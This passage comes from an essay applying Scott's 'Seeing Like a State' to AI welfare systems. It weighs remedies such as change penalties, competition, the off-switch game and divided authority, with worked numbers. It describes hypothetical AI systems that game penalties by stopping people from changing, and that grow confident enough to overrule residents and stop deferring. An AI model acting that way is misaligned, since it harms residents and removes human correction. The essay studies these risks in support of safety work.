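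The city could instead waive the charge for people who agree to the change. This would allow the reading course and voluntary vaccination but still discourage forced resettlement. But young children can't consent to their schooling, and vaccination protects other people as well as those who accept it. A persuasive system might also get residents to agree to almost anything. The city would probably need an elected body to approve exemptions for schools and vaccines one at a time.

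The penalty for changing people could fail in two other ways. It can cover only changes that someone measures, so the system might incur very little penalty for moving Ana if the records had never included her garden. And if the penalty compares people with how they are today, the system could reduce it by preventing them from changing on their own. The main evidence comes from a penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested on simulated tastes, which are much easier to measure than a way of life.

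### Competition and the right to leave

A system can't impose much on people who can easily go elsewhere. Competition therefore makes premise 2, that the system can raise its score by changing people, less likely to hold. A result by Hardt and colleagues on interchangeable firms supports this in theory. There is also some historical support, since farmers in Tanzania limited the harm of planned villages by fleeing them.

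How much protection people get depends on how hard it is for them to leave. In the home-help example, standard flats left residents 1.5 units worse off when the city had no model and 3.9 units worse off when its model left a fifth of the variation unexplained. If another city offered the old way of life but moving there made them 3 units worse off, residents would leave in the second case and stay in the flats in the first. Old people, poor people and those who rely on their neighbours usually find it hardest to move, and their lives are also the most likely to be missing from the records.

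The system's response to someone leaving would depend on its social welfare function. Under policy B in the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Carla scored 5, 6 and 7. If Ana left, the total would fall from 18 to 13, so a system that maximized the total would have a reason to keep her. But the average would rise from 6 to 6.5, and the lowest score from 5 to 6. A system that maximized either would count her departure as an improvement, unless the city still included people who had left in the calculation.

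Competition between cities can also leave residents worse off. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, cities would compete for those companies and might spend less on residents to attract them. And if every city bought its welfare system from the same supplier, people who moved to another city would find the same kind of flats there.

### Keeping the objective uncertain

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, because an objection is evidence about its goal. This proposal directly counters premise 5. In the off-switch game, a simple model from 2017, Russell and colleagues showed that such a machine does best by letting a person switch it off, as long as the person can be trusted to choose well.

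The result depends on how reliable people are and how uncertain the system is. In the home-help example, suppose again that the move either gains 2.5 units with no hidden harm or does hidden harm and loses 1.5. The system can decide for itself or let residents decide, and residents choose wrongly one time in ten.

| Chance of hidden harm, in the system's estimate | Expected gain if it decides | Expected gain if residents decide |
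|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.77 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.01 |

The system does better by deferring until its estimate falls below about 16 per cent. Below that, it expects residents' mistakes to do more harm than its own, so it overrules them. This is reasonable if the estimate is right. But a system trained on records that omit gardens could become very confident that nobody would miss them, and so stop deferring in just the cases where it was wrong.

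Designers could keep the system from becoming too confident, or give residents a veto that it has no power to override. They would have to decide who holds the veto. An agency that sees only the recorded scores would have no reason to stop a reform that raised them, so giving that agency the veto would not help Ana. The evidence for this remedy is mostly mathematical. The experiment described earlier, in which a planner could pay to ask residents what they would lose, could test it.

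### Dividing authority

A city could also split authority, for example by letting each district run its own welfare system. No single system could then change everyone, which limits premise 2. Residents and officials could compare districts, which would make harm easier to notice and so weaken premise 5. The comparison of American welfare systems was possible only because states and counties had made different choices.

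This protection depends on the centres deciding independently. If each of five districts has a 20 per cent chance of adopting a harmful reform and they choose separately, the chance that all five adopt it is about 1 in 3,000. If all five run copies of one model on the same data, the chance is 1 in 5.

Separate institutions can also fail together because they face the same pressures. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies, governments and culture influence one another for bad purposes as well as good. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their money to shape law and public opinion. Using one institution to fix another can also leave people dependent on the one that does the fixing. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them from taxes on AI, their income is safer, but the state gains power over them. Jedlička is more hopeful about differences between countries,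 and expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow separate paths because their laws and institutions differ so much.

Divided authority can even increase the demand for legibility. Districts that share hospitals and transfer residents' records need common categories, much as the ambulance dispatcher needed the name Route 77. The districts could limit this demand by sharing only the information each service needs.

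### Scott's four rules

Scott ended *Seeing Like a State* with four rules for planners who accept that they can't foresee everything their plans will do:

1. Take small steps, and observe the results before taking the next one.
2. Favour reversibility, so that mistakes can be undone.
3. Plan on surprises, by choosing designs that can adapt to them.
4. Plan on human inventiveness, by assuming that the people who join a project later will know how to improve it.

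All four work mainly against premise 5, because they give people more time and more ways to correct a mistake. The first rule could greatly limit the harm. If a city of 200,000 moved everyone into standard flats and each resident lost 1.5 units, the total loss would be 300,000 units. A trial with 2,000 residents would limit it to 3,000. But the system would measure a gain of 2.5 units per resident in the trial, so the city would expand it unless someone other than the system had asked those residents how they were. The steps have to be slow as well as small. A system that moved 1 per cent of residents every week would finish in less than two years, and some harms take longer than that to appear. The small groups of beech in Saxony's spruce forests, for example, took a century to show their full effect.

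It is hard to keep a promise that a reform can be reversed. The city could keep Ana's old home and garden empty for two years, which would cost money but give her a real choice. But it couldn't stop her neighbours from moving away or finding someone else to mind their children, and the officials who knew how to run the old service might have retired. Reforms that can't be undone may need stricter rules for public approval, perhaps including a larger majority, and the system's own forecast should not determine which reforms those are.

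A city that plans for surprises needs slack, such as flats with movable walls or unallocated money. An optimizer will tend to treat an empty room as waste, because its score includes the room's cost but can't include an unforeseen need the room might meet. The city would therefore have to keep some resources outside the system's control. The private gardens that Soviet peasants kept after the famine similarly gave families some food that didn't depend on the plan.

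The fourth rule conflicts most directly with legibility-seeking, because people who improve a design also make it less uniform. Residents of identical flats might swap mealtimes, grow tomatoes on the stairs and look after one another's children without telling the city. Horning quotes Scott's view that the more strictly an authority imposes its order, the more unofficial practices people need to keep that order going, and expects the same to happen around AI systems. These practices would make life better, but the city could wrongly credit the standard flats for the rise in residents' scores. A system that could see every unofficial arrangement might then forbid them all as departures from the plan, and the plan might fail because it had depended on them.
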